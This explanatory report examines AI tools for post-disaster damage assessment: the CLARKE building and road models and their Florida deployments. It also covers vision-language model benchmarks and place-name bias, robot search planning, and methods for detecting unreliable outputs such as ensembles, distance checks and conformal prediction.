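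The collection has large gaps. Hurricane Ian accounts for two-thirds of the buildings, every disaster was in the United States, and none was an earthquake or tsunami.

For the first version of CLARKE, Manzini and colleagues trained eight models on 17,624 buildings from six of the disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from the other four. The test disasters were Hurricanes Michael and Idalia, a wildfire in Florida and a tornado outbreak in Kentucky. The training disasters included no wildfires or tornadoes, so the test also covered new types of hazard. The table gives each model's macro F1, first with outlines that people had moved into place and then with the original outlines.

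| Model | Corrected outlines | Original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Attention U-Net | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| ResNet101 with DeepLabv3Plus | 0.498 | 0.479 |
| Pretrained vision transformer with UperNet | 0.382 | 0.365 |
| ResNet101 with PSPNet | 0.380 | 0.371 |
| Vision transformer with UperNet | 0.310 | 0.309 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.258 | 0.249 |
| Pretrained vision transformer with Segmenter | 0.175 | 0.164 |
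| Vision transformer with Segmenter | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Random guessing | 0.175 | 0.175 |

A U-Net shrinks an image to capture its overall layout, then expands it to label each pixel. The attention version also learns which parts of the image to emphasise. It scored 0.511, nearly three times the score from guessing, and the developers chose it for deployment.

Macro F1 gives the few un-classified buildings as much weight as the many undamaged ones, so the score doesn't mean that the model graded 51% of the buildings correctly. A score this low does mean that the model often confused some of the grades or missed them altogether. The true score may be slightly lower, because the developers chose this model by its score on the test disasters, where it led the second-best model by only 0.013.

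### Debby and Helene

Florida's drone teams flew for their own purposes, so the developers had little control over the images they received and used whatever was available and suitable. Pennsylvania also asked the developers to analyse flooding from Debby's remnants, using photographs from a crewed aircraft. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| Place | Storm | Aircraft | Ground sample distance | Data sent |
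|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida | Debby | Drone | 4.51 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania | Debby's remnants | Crewed aircraft | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida | Helene | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida | Helene | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

In Florida, CLARKE graded 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene. Computing the grades for all 415 took about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds per building. Members of the research team ran the model remotely and checked all its output before delivery.

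The total is a poor measure of how useful the results were. The reported data volume for Helene equals the Mayo and Dekle Beach files combined, so the total appears to include the buildings at Dekle Beach, whose grades the researchers withheld. Manzini and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not yet have meaningful measurements of the system's effect on the response.

The model did poorly in Pennsylvania. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) says the likely reason is that the area is rural and mountainous, while the training data contain no mountains.

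### How a weak connection changed the grades

The main failure in Florida began when the field team sent emergency managers a reduced copy of its orthomosaic. The decision was sensible, because wireless links near Dekle Beach were slow and a smaller file would arrive sooner. The copy was only 15 megabytes. At a steady 10 megabits per second, it would take 12 seconds to send, while the 14.1 gigabytes from Branford would take more than three hours.

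A person can still recognise a collapsed house in such an image, but the reduced copy was much coarser than any image the model was trained on. The orthomosaics in the dataset have an average ground sample distance of 3.74 centimetres per pixel, and the coarsest has 12.7. A one-metre hole in a roof is about 27 pixels wide at the average resolution but only 4 pixels wide at 25.3 centimetres per pixel. The missing connection had therefore caused distribution shift, even though the drone, camera and damage were of familiar kinds.

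The software still produced a grade for every building, but the researchers judged the output invalid and didn't pass it on. After the field teams had left, the researchers got the full-resolution images and ran the model again. Manzini and colleagues found that the grades from the two runs differed for 82.6% of the buildings, which matches 38 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected at Dekle Beach. Two people choosing among five labels at random would disagree on 80% of the buildings.

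The 82.6% is not an error rate, because the full-resolution grades could also be wrong. It also treats a change from "minor damage" to "major damage" the same as one from "no damage" to "destroyed". But a figure this high shows that the grades depended heavily on how the team sent the image, so withholding them was right.

Experts noticed the problem in this case, but software could catch it automatically, because an orthomosaic file normally records its pixel size. A simple rule could block grading whenever the pixels are coarser than those in the training data. The rule would not catch an image that someone had reduced and then enlarged, since enlarging adds pixels without restoring the detail.

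### Outlines that miss the buildings

*Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) measured how well Microsoft's outlines matched 21,619 buildings in images from small drones (sUAS, or small uncrewed aerial systems). On average, the outlines were about 2.8 metres out of place. If the outline of a house 10 metres square is 2.8 metres too far to one side, 28% of the outline covers the ground next to the house, and the software misses the same share of the roof.

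The errors come from both the outlines and the drone map. The satellite images used to draw the outlines may be mispositioned or too coarse to show exact edges, and extracting the outlines adds further mistakes. The drone's satellite positioning is also imprecise, and stitching its images together can stretch or rotate parts of the map. As a result, the size and direction of the error vary within a single orthomosaic, so moving all the outlines by the same amount, a common remedy for satellite images, can't correct it.

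People therefore have to draw arrows from a sample of outlines to the correct positions. Software then moves every other outline by the same distance and direction as the nearest arrow. At Dekle Beach, 13 arrows were enough to correct all 46 outlines.

To see how much the outlines mattered, the researchers graded damage on the full-resolution Dekle Beach map using both the original and the corrected outlines. The grades differed for 39.1% of the buildings, which matches 18 of 46.

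In their paper on CLARKE's development, Manzini and colleagues described this result as the performance loss of "at least 39.1%" mentioned earlier. The experiment doesn't support "at least", because it compared the two sets of grades with each other, not with the true damage. When two runs give a building different grades, at most one of them can be right, so the original outlines could have caused up to 18 more errors than the corrected ones, the same number or fewer. The loss of accuracy was therefore at most 39.1 percentage points.

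The test on the four unseen disasters gives a better estimate of the loss, because people had labelled those buildings. In that test, using the original outlines lowered the Attention U-Net's macro F1 from 0.511 to 0.492, a relative loss of about 4%. The loss can be much larger in individual neighbourhoods. In an example from Tioga County, correcting the outlines changed six of seven grades.

### Minutes or a day?

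CLARKE computes damage assessments in minutes, but in the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene, Manzini and colleagues waited about a day in every case between hearing of a flight and having usable images. Sending the data caused the longest delays. When Manzini says in a Texas A&M announcement (2026) that CLARKE delivers assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours", the minutes cover the computing but not this wait.

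| | Debby and Helene, 2024 | Florida and Missouri exercise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the images to the model | About a day | About an hour |
| Running the model | 18 minutes for 415 buildings | 3.5 minutes per orthomosaic |

With a day's wait for the images, even a model that ran instantly would have saved only about 1% of the total time. Other urgent work also took priority over sending images, and during Hurricane Helene someone had to carry one orthomosaic to the emergency managers by hand. Satellite internet doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Harvard Kennedy School's *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that Manzini's team quickly overwhelmed its Starlink connection while responding to Hurricane Ian.

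The claim is more plausible if the computer travels with the drone team. The team would then have to send only the grades and addresses, which contain very little data. Manzini and colleagues estimate that this could bring decisions forward by at least a day, but they describe the gain as theoretical. The 2024 deployments did not achieve it because the model ran elsewhere.

### Adoption and a larger trial

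By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico had been trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M. That suggests considerable interest, but it isn't a measure of how many agencies use the system. After an earlier course for 91 people, only 21 answered a survey about whether they expected to use CLARKE in the 2025 hurricane season. Nine said yes, eleven said maybe and one said no. In October 2026, Manzini and colleagues still listed only Debby and Helene as operational deployments, although they wrote that Florida was in a position to use the building model during the 2026 season.

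The largest trial since then was an exercise on 19 May 2026, in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent images to a centre in Tallahassee as they would after a catastrophe. A new version of CLARKE processed nine orthomosaics containing 320 buildings. Its micro F1 was 0.834, which is the same as accuracy when each building gets exactly one grade, so it graded about 267 buildings correctly.

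That is much higher than 0.511, but the two figures measure different things. No disaster had taken place, and only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. A program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored about 0.90, higher than CLARKE. If the developers trained the new version on roughly equal shares of all five grades, as they did its predecessor, it may have been biased towards predicting far more damage than there was.

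In the exercise, the process worked with images from several teams, and the building model did not obviously fail on the two Missouri maps. But there was so little damage that the exercise could hardly test whether the model can distinguish a slightly damaged house from a badly damaged one. These results support a narrower conclusion than that of Manzini and colleagues, who call the model "mature" and say it should work well in unfamiliar places.

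It did uncover some new errors. The model labelled a long factory "un-classified", possibly because the training data contain few large buildings. Shadows in the early morning or late afternoon also led to wrong labels, so the researchers advise pilots to fly around midday or under cloud when they can. The map also had a single outline for a whole apartment complex, which a damage model cannot correct.

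### Why the road model is less reliable

CLARKE also grades roads, using lines from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. The version that Florida used in 2024 labeled each stretch of road as clear, partly affected or totally affected. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, tested it on the same four unseen disasters. Its intersection over union, measured by road length, was 0.839 for clear roads, 0.160 for totally affected ones and only 0.002 for partly affected ones. A road with a few fallen branches or some standing water was very likely to get the wrong label.

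In the 2026 exercise, the model made the opposite mistake and labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the researchers expected about 5%. On one short stretch of road, it labelled nearly 80% as totally damaged. The main cause seems to have been misplaced road lines, which led the model to grade the grass beside the road. Shadows, trees and dark asphalt also caused errors.

Manzini and colleagues concluded that the road model "is not ready for operational deployment". In its announcement a month later, Texas A&M still promoted CLARKE's ability to help crews find routes around damaged roads. An agency that adopts the system should judge its building and road results separately, because a wrong road grade could send an ambulance on a long detour or into a blocked street.

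### Attempts to fix the failures

The developers have worked on models that accept images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites, to cope with their different resolutions. The building model in the 2026 exercise used a vision transformer pretrained with a method designed to account for ground sample distance. It's not clear that this solves the Dekle Beach problem, because the coarsest map in the exercise had pixels 12.7 centimetres wide, half the width of those in the reduced Dekle Beach image. In the earlier comparison of eight models, a pretrained model with the same type of encoder and decoder scored 0.382, well below the Attention U-Net, although the developers may have improved it since.

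Automatic alignment is less advanced. In *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini and Gottron describe work on models that would move outlines into place, but the version of CLARKE used in the exercise did not do this. The researchers didn't need to move any outlines by hand, perhaps partly because some of the images showed large commercial buildings. An error of 3 metres matters less for a warehouse than for a small house.

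*DragOSM* (2025) describes a more general method that could help, in which a model learns to correct old map outlines. During training, the software shifts correct outlines by random amounts, and the model learns to move them back. CLARKE doesn't use this method. Disasters would be a hard test for the method because a flood, for example, may sweep a house away, leaving no walls or roof to align the outline with.

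There has been more progress on computing near the scene. Manzini and Gottron report that CLARKE can now run on a standard laptop without an internet connection. It takes roughly 7 minutes to process 2,000 houses, according to the notice for a September 2025 training course at Texas A&M. Murphy told DroneXL (2025) that rural counties, which often lose their wireless connections, could then act without waiting for state or federal agencies to inspect the images.

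Even so, images in the 2026 exercise went to a central data manager with a powerful desktop computer. The uploads took about an hour, although the phone and data networks were intact. Manzini and colleagues want to move the computing to the drone teams, but they also insist that someone with machine-learning expertise must check the results. Few drone teams are likely to include such a person, so moving the computing could also remove the check that stopped the faulty Dekle Beach grades.

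One possible compromise is to run the model in the field and send an expert the grades with a small, full-resolution picture of each building. At 300 kilobytes each, pictures of the 46 buildings at Dekle Beach would have totaled about 14 megabytes, slightly less than the reduced map the team sent.

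## Describing and reasoning about the scene with vision-language models

CLARKE can sort a house into one of five categories, but a dispatcher may need to know whether an ambulance can reach it. A vision-language model can answer such a question in words without new labels or another round of training. Compared with a detector that has a fixed list of classes, it adds:

- Open questions, such as "What is blocking this road?"
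- Relations between objects, such as whether a power line is lying across a car or behind it.
- Written reports for people who don't work with maps.
- Search goals in words. An operator can type "backpack", and a robot will look for one.

### From image to answer

Most of these models work in four steps:

1. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
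2. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the patches and the request together, layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets each word draw on the patches and words before it.
4. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats.

Unsupported statements can enter a report at several points. If the software shrinks a photograph before step 1, a small detail such as a hand may be lost. In step 4, the model chooses each new word based on the earlier words as well as the image. Once a report contains "severe flooding", a phrase such as "stranded residents" becomes more likely, even if nobody is visible.

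The wording of the request also matters. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether overhead images from 43 disasters showed damaged buildings. They changed only one sentence in the request, and that sentence named a place without mentioning a disaster.

| Place named in the request | False alarms on intact scenes | Damaged scenes detected |
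|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The true place, known for a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose false alarms rose by 12.1 percentage points when the request named the true place. Adding the date of the disaster raised the average false-alarm rate to 21.6%. Given both place and date, models reported damage 9.2% of the time even when the image was a plain grey rectangle, compared with 0.8% without them.

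The researchers could inspect the internal states of ten of the models. A simple classifier using those states could distinguish damaged scenes from intact ones equally well whether or not the models were given the place and date. The models had therefore kept the visual evidence, but their knowledge about the place outweighed it. When the researchers blocked all attention to the place and date, false alarms in nine of these models fell from 32.8% to 11.3%.

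### Three mistakes on one flooded street

Imagine a photograph of a flooded street. Water reaches the door handles of the houses. Four cars stand in the water, one with only its roof showing, and a woman is waiting on the porch of the house on the right. The roofs of the houses are all intact.

A vision-language model might mistake the roof of a submerged car for a floating board and report that no vehicle is submerged. Rescuers may then never check whether anyone is inside. *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) shows a real example in which GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both missed a clearly visible submerged vehicle.

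Another model might recognise everything in the picture but count three cars, or place the woman on the left-hand porch. After the second error, a boat crew would go to the wrong house, even though the report correctly mentions a woman who needs help.

A model can also describe a scene correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment* (Zhang, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving a museum flooded by Hurricane Harvey. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the severe flooding around the building but graded the damage as little or none because the roof looked intact.

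A developer can tell these mistakes apart by prompting the model to list its observations and their positions before its conclusion, then checking each one against the image. A sharper photograph may reveal the car, but it won't correct the reasoning about the houses.

### What the benchmarks measured

DisasterVQA contains 4,405 questions about 1,395 photographs, mostly taken at ground level and shared online. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and people corrected and selected them. Al-Mohannadi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini did best overall. It answered 91% of yes-or-no questions and 83% of open-ended questions correctly, and had an F1 score of 0.85 on multiple choice.

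Scores varied much more by topic. On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged about 93% for building damage, but only 72% to 84% for whether a place was accessible, which matters most for routing. On open questions about exposed people and property, many of which required counting, they averaged 58%. On multiple choice, the average F1 was 0.90 for the type and severity of the hazard and 0.63 for details of flooding. Only 12 of the images showed no disaster, so the benchmark is a weak test for false alarms.

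*DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 134,108 records covering 15 types of task. It combines satellite images from before and after disasters with the function of each building, such as home, school or hospital, where OpenStreetMap recorded it. The team tested five open models on 3,171 examples, then fine-tuned two of the models by training them further on examples of these tasks.

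| Task | Best original model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Damage grade, accuracy | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Building function, accuracy | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Building function, macro F1 | 30.1% | 37.0% |
| Spatial relations between buildings, accuracy | 53.4% | 70.7% |
| Which building to respond to first, accuracy | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| Total number of buildings, average error | 66.0 | 25.2 |

Most labelled buildings were homes, so accuracy on building function was high despite poor recognition of rarer types such as hospitals and fire stations, which may matter most in a response. The results on priorities are also uncertain, because the test may have had only 42 questions, a number that fits all the published percentages. If it did, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B raised its number of correct answers from 13 to 16.

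Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, used 1.24 million images from social media. GPT-5 wrote the captions, questions and answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro then proposed corrections to the text for the 38,254 test images, and people checked samples. The researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the rest of the data and compared it with GPT-5 and nine open models. Among the general models, GPT-5 did best on nearly every measure.

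| Measure | GPT-5 | Fine-tuned 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, overlap in wording with the reference | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| Captions, agreement on facts | 64.8 | 69.4 |
| Open questions, overlap in wording | 26.5 | 44.2 |
| Open questions, agreement on facts | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Type of incident, accuracy | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Locating relevant objects, F1 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Multiple choice, accuracy | 77.7% | 77.7% |

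The fine-tuned model's large lead is in wording, which it learned from GPT-5's annotations. Its lead on facts is at most 4.6 points. Some of the multiple-choice answers marked correct may be doubtful, because GPT-5 wrote the questions with its earlier notes on the image available, but matched the answer key only 77.7% of the time when it had just the image. However, human reviewers found few errors in the captions and open answers they sampled.

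### Newer models on a counting test

Only one of these three benchmarks, DisasterVLG, tested GPT-5, and more capable general models have since appeared. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* compares two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with SIREN on 15 disasters. SIREN locates every building and road, uses trained classifiers to predict properties such as "destroyed" or "residential", and runs a short program that selects and counts objects. The figures are average errors per pair of images.

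| What to count | SIREN | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 2.90 | 4.74 | 5.97 | 9.31 |
| Destroyed buildings | 1.13 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Blocked road segments | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.59 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on blocked roads and destroyed homes than a program that always answers zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to SIREN on blocked roads. SIREN had an advantage because its developers trained it on labelled images from the same dataset, while the general models received only instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its low reasoning setting. In a smaller trial, the high setting reduced its error for damaged buildings but increased it for destroyed ones.

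### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is to attach every claim to the part of the image that supports it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterAgent*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. Specialised tools outline buildings, roads, water and other regions in the images from before and after the disaster.
2. The software matches regions between the two images and labels each one as maintained, shrunk, expanded, changed to another type, disappeared or newly appeared.
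3. A vision-language model turns these changes into short claims and rates its confidence in each, and the system removes weak claims.
4. The model writes a report in which citations link the statements to outlined regions or other evidence.

The system raised the underlying model's average report score by 13.5% on the DisasterM3 benchmark and its score for similarity to reference captions by 15.3% on the RSCC benchmark. Neither figure measures how many false statements a responder would catch by following the citations.

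A citation can also point to bad evidence. The software labels a region "disappeared" if its best match in the later image has an intersection over union below 0.3. If the two images are misaligned by 5.4 metres, an intact house 10 metres square would overlap its own later outline by 46 square metres out of a combined 154, a ratio just under 0.3. The report could then cite a real outline as evidence that an intact house had disappeared, so a reviewer needs to look at both images.

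SIREN's structured output helps it answer questions that combine several conditions, such as how many damaged buildings have no clear road nearby. Its error on these questions was 7.7% to 28.9% lower than the best competing system's. A responder can also see which buildings it counted. But the structure doesn't correct wrong classifications, and each one can affect every answer that uses it.

Chen and colleagues measured how well common safeguards reduced the false alarms caused by naming a place and date. Without any safeguard, naming them increased false alarms by 14.5 points.

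| Safeguard | Remaining increase in false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely only on the image | 3.3 points | Detection of real damage fell by 21.3 points |
| Asking for a description of visible damage first | 9.5 points | More false alarms when the request named no place |
| Adding an estimate from SKAI, a damage detector | 8.2 points | Needs a second system |
| Adding the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 points | Nobody has this figure during a disaster |
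| Taking a majority vote of 27 models | 12.3 points | 27 answers for every image |

The vote helped little because many models made the same mistake. Even supplying the true share of damaged buildings didn't remove the effect, so a better detector can't solve the problem as long as the language model gives the final answer. The software could instead show the detector's figure beside the model's answer and send cases where they disagree to a person.

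SKAI provides a second assessment, but a different kind of sensor could provide independent evidence. On the flooded street, a thermal image could confirm that the woman is on the porch, and a water gauge could confirm the depth. The evidence that vision-language models can combine such data by themselves is weaker. Tehrani and colleagues gave models radar images alongside ordinary ones and did not find that this alone solved the models' difficulties with building function and priorities.

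Training can also improve how models grade damage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on human-checked explanations of damage grades. The model then graded 101 of 129 social media posts correctly, up from 95, and its macro F1 rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. Of the 22 posts showing mild damage, it graded 10 correctly, up from 2. Because 96 of the 129 posts showed severe damage, always answering "severe" would have graded one more post correctly than the original model did.

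Next came preference training, which uses pairs of explanations, one that people preferred and one they rejected. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β(a − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here *a* is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred explanation since training began, *b* is the corresponding increase for the rejected one, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred explanation more strongly. With only 229 training pairs, the effect was small. On 29 test posts, the number of correct grades fell from 17 to 16, while another AI model rated the explanations slightly higher on three of four scales.

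Such training can also encourage guesses. Given a picture of a forest fire with no buildings in view, the original Qwen model declined to grade the damage. The fine-tuned version graded it "severe", partly because the fire could threaten buildings nearby. This grade matched the dataset's label, and Zhang and colleagues count it as an improvement. But a responder listing damaged buildings would receive a claim the image doesn't support.

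### Choosing where a robot goes

*VULCAN* proposes using a vision-language model to plan for several robots in a burning building. The model would receive an overhead map that labels every robot and every frontier (a boundary between explored and unexplored space), along with the estimated smoke and temperature at each frontier. It would assign a frontier to each robot, and conventional software would plan the robot's path and slow it near hazards or steer it around them.

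The developers have not yet tested this full design. They ran three simpler methods and Co-NavGPT, an existing planner based on a vision-language model, on 200 simulated searches, with and without fire. Chairs, beds and other household objects stood in for people.

| Planner | Success without fire | Success in fire | Steps in fire | Hazard exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.6% | 65.1% | 267 | 11.2 |
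| Cost-utility | 62.8% | 60.8% | 207 | 8.5 |
| Random | 63.1% | 62.5% | 215 | 7.2 |
| Co-NavGPT | 66.6% | 66.0% | 188 | 4.9 |

In fire, Co-NavGPT's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than the greedy method's, a difference of about two searches in 200, which is too small to show that it succeeds more often. It had a clearer advantage in exposure to heat and smoke, which was 57% lower, partly because it took 30% fewer steps. Its developers designed it for ordinary buildings, so the result doesn't show that a language model can reason about fire.

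In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOE, a simpler relative of vision-language models, on a real four-legged robot. This detector outlines objects that match words such as "human", "bag" and "backpack", but it can't answer questions or write reports. The search software maps the evidence for and against an object at each spot, then sends the robot to where another look should reduce the uncertainty.

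An empty view counts as evidence that an object is absent only if the robot was close enough. An object of radius R at distance r appears 2fR/r pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software gives an empty view full weight if the object would be at least 40 pixels wide, and no weight at 18 pixels or below. With a focal length of 700 pixels, for example, an empty view has full weight up to 7 metres and none beyond about 16 metres if the object's radius is 20 centimetres. For a radius of 5 centimetres, the limits are 1.75 and about 3.9 metres.

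Choosing the wrong size can therefore end a search too early. On a roadside course, the robot found all eight objects when the software assumed a radius of 0.2 metres, but only four when it assumed 1.2 metres. Each figure comes from a single run.

The partly collapsed building was harder. In the main run there, the robot covered all the accessible ground in 221 seconds without human help and found three of four objects, but the detector mistook rubble for a human. In two runs with other settings, the robot found two objects in one and one in the other. Coverage was 100% in all three runs, but overall recall was only 50%. The software counted ground as searched assuming that YOLOE would recognise an object of the expected size, but YOLOE often missed objects against the rubble.

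Across all 11 missions at three sites, the robot covered an average of 98.7% of the accessible area and operated without intervention 97.6% of the time. These figures are good evidence that it navigated well, but the building runs show that its recognition was weaker than its navigation.

### Deciding where to send a team

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the effect of place names carries over to rescue decisions. Each model had to choose where to send one search-and-rescue team, based on images of an intact site and a damaged one. One site was given the name of a place known for a disaster, and the other the name of a place without one. The models chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name, and 26 of the 27 models showed this effect.

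When the models assessed one site at a time, they sent teams to intact sites 7.8 percentage points more often under the disaster-linked name. A coordinator could replace place names with neutral labels such as "sector 4", but the models may still guess the location from the image. In a separate test on 204 images without visible damage, open models reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they wrongly placed the scene in a country affected by conflict, compared with 6.9% when they placed it, correctly or not, in a country unaffected by conflict.

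These were single choices, far simpler than a full emergency plan, with no travel times, crew limits or changing reports, and no human checked the answers. But a model that sends its only team to an intact site because of the site's name isn't ready to allocate teams without supervision. The low scores on response priority in DisasterInsight support the same conclusion.

### General models or specialised ones?

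The main argument for a general model is that nobody knows in advance what responders will ask. A general model can answer a new question at once, while SIREN needs more labelled examples before it can recognise a property outside its list. Specialised training may also bring little benefit. Diba and colleagues' model only matched GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests models on drone images, reports that the specialised DisasterVL beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at inferring how a hazard would spread (81.0% to 76.5%) but trailed it at classifying the situation (91.9% to 94.1%).

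Training on satellite images can make a model less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that naming the site of a disaster instead of an ordinary place raised false alarms by 44 points in GeoChat, a model specialised for such images. The increase was six times as large as in the general model that GeoChat is based on.

The case for specialised systems is strongest for narrow, repeated tasks. SIREN answered eight counting questions about a pair of images in 0.64 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 and 98 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, and it was more accurate on every question. It has only 0.11 billion parameters, so a field team could plausibly run it on a local computer. The two general models run on their providers' servers and need an internet connection, which a disaster may have cut.

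An agency could combine the two by having a general model translate a responder's question into a program and leaving the recognition and counting to specialised classifiers. SIREN has an optional translator that does this using Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the published tests the researchers wrote the programs themselves, so they did not measure how often the translator would misinterpret a question.

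## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and adapting on site

A damage grader or vision-language model usually gives an answer for every image, including images it can't handle. Responders need to estimate when the model is likely to be wrong, ideally before anyone has inspected the buildings. If the model seems unreliable, they have to decide whether to adjust it, train it on local examples or stop using it.

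### Warning signs and their blind spots

The easiest warning sign to compute is a low probability for the chosen label. But a classifier only compares the labels on its list, so it can be confident about an object that fits none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only on cars and trucks. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to have the features that separate trucks from cars. In their tests, an alarm threshold that let through 95% of familiar photographs also let through, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Confidence was also often low for familiar photographs that showed several objects.

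An ensemble adds a second sign, disagreement between models that developers trained separately for the same task. A common measure uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

Suppose one model gives a house a 95% chance of being intact and another gives it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both models give 95%, the disagreement is zero, even if the house has collapsed.

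The worst case is a confident error shared by every member of an ensemble, because nothing in the output reveals it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose wrong answers expose a failure only when they differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that adding members may not help if they all share one frozen image encoder.

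A third check measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance D does this for each class:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the new image's feature vector, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The software raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away.

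Li, Matgen and Chini (2026), in *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping*, used a related measure, the density of training data around the new features. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a familiar one and is 0.5 for guessing. Feature density scored 0.921 and an ensemble scored 0.603. Abstaining on flagged inputs reduced the share of water the model missed from 36.9% to 28.5%.

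Distance checks fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new input from familiar ones. In Li, Lu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced similar features for dogs and cats, and the distance check scored 0.537. Cloud may cause the same problem in damage mapping, because in the tests described earlier it changed the features of satellite-trained encoders relatively little.

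A model also will not necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that two standard shift detectors raised alarms for every task, whether the shift was harmless or catastrophic.

### When two views agree

A different sensor or viewpoint can reveal errors that copies of one model share. In *When Satellite and Street Views Disagree*, Yang and Zou (2026) trained one damage model on overhead images and another on ground-level photographs of the same places. The last column below is calculated from their published accuracies.

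| Disaster | Views disagreed | At least one view right when they disagreed | Best combined model right when they disagreed | Both wrong when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eaton fire, 2025 | 9.6% | 96% | 77% | About 2% |
| Hurricane Ian | 33.2% | 90% | 62% | About 21% |
| Hurricane Milton | 25.7% | 96% | 65% | About 17% |

For Ian, the ground-level model was wrong on 29.7% of all image pairs. About 15.6 percentage points of that came from pairs on which the views disagreed, and the other 14.1 came from the 66.8% of pairs on which they agreed, so the model was wrong on 21% of the pairs with agreement. Agreement was strong evidence that the model was right at Eaton, where photographers had aimed at each building, but weak evidence after the hurricanes, where the ground images were street panoramas that rarely showed a building prominently. The Ian test may also understate the model's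 error rate, because 299 of its 300 test images came from street-view sequences that also appeared in training.

Disagreements are useful for choosing what a person should check, since one of the two views is nearly always right. Low confidence was a worse guide at Eaton because burned-down houses were easy to classify. The models were therefore less uncertain in the worst-hit areas, and a reviewer following the uncertainty map would have gone to the wrong places. Disagreement rose with damage at Eaton, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant for Milton.

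### Split conformal prediction, step by step

None of these scores comes with a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction supplies one by letting the model give several labels when it is unsure. The split version, which *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) applies to maps of flash-flood risk, works as follows:

1. Train the model, keeping some labelled cases aside for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means the model did badly.
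3. Sort the n scores and choose an error target α. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 15%. A house with probabilities of 5% for no damage, 55% for minor damage, 30% for major damage and 10% for destroyed would get the set "minor or major".

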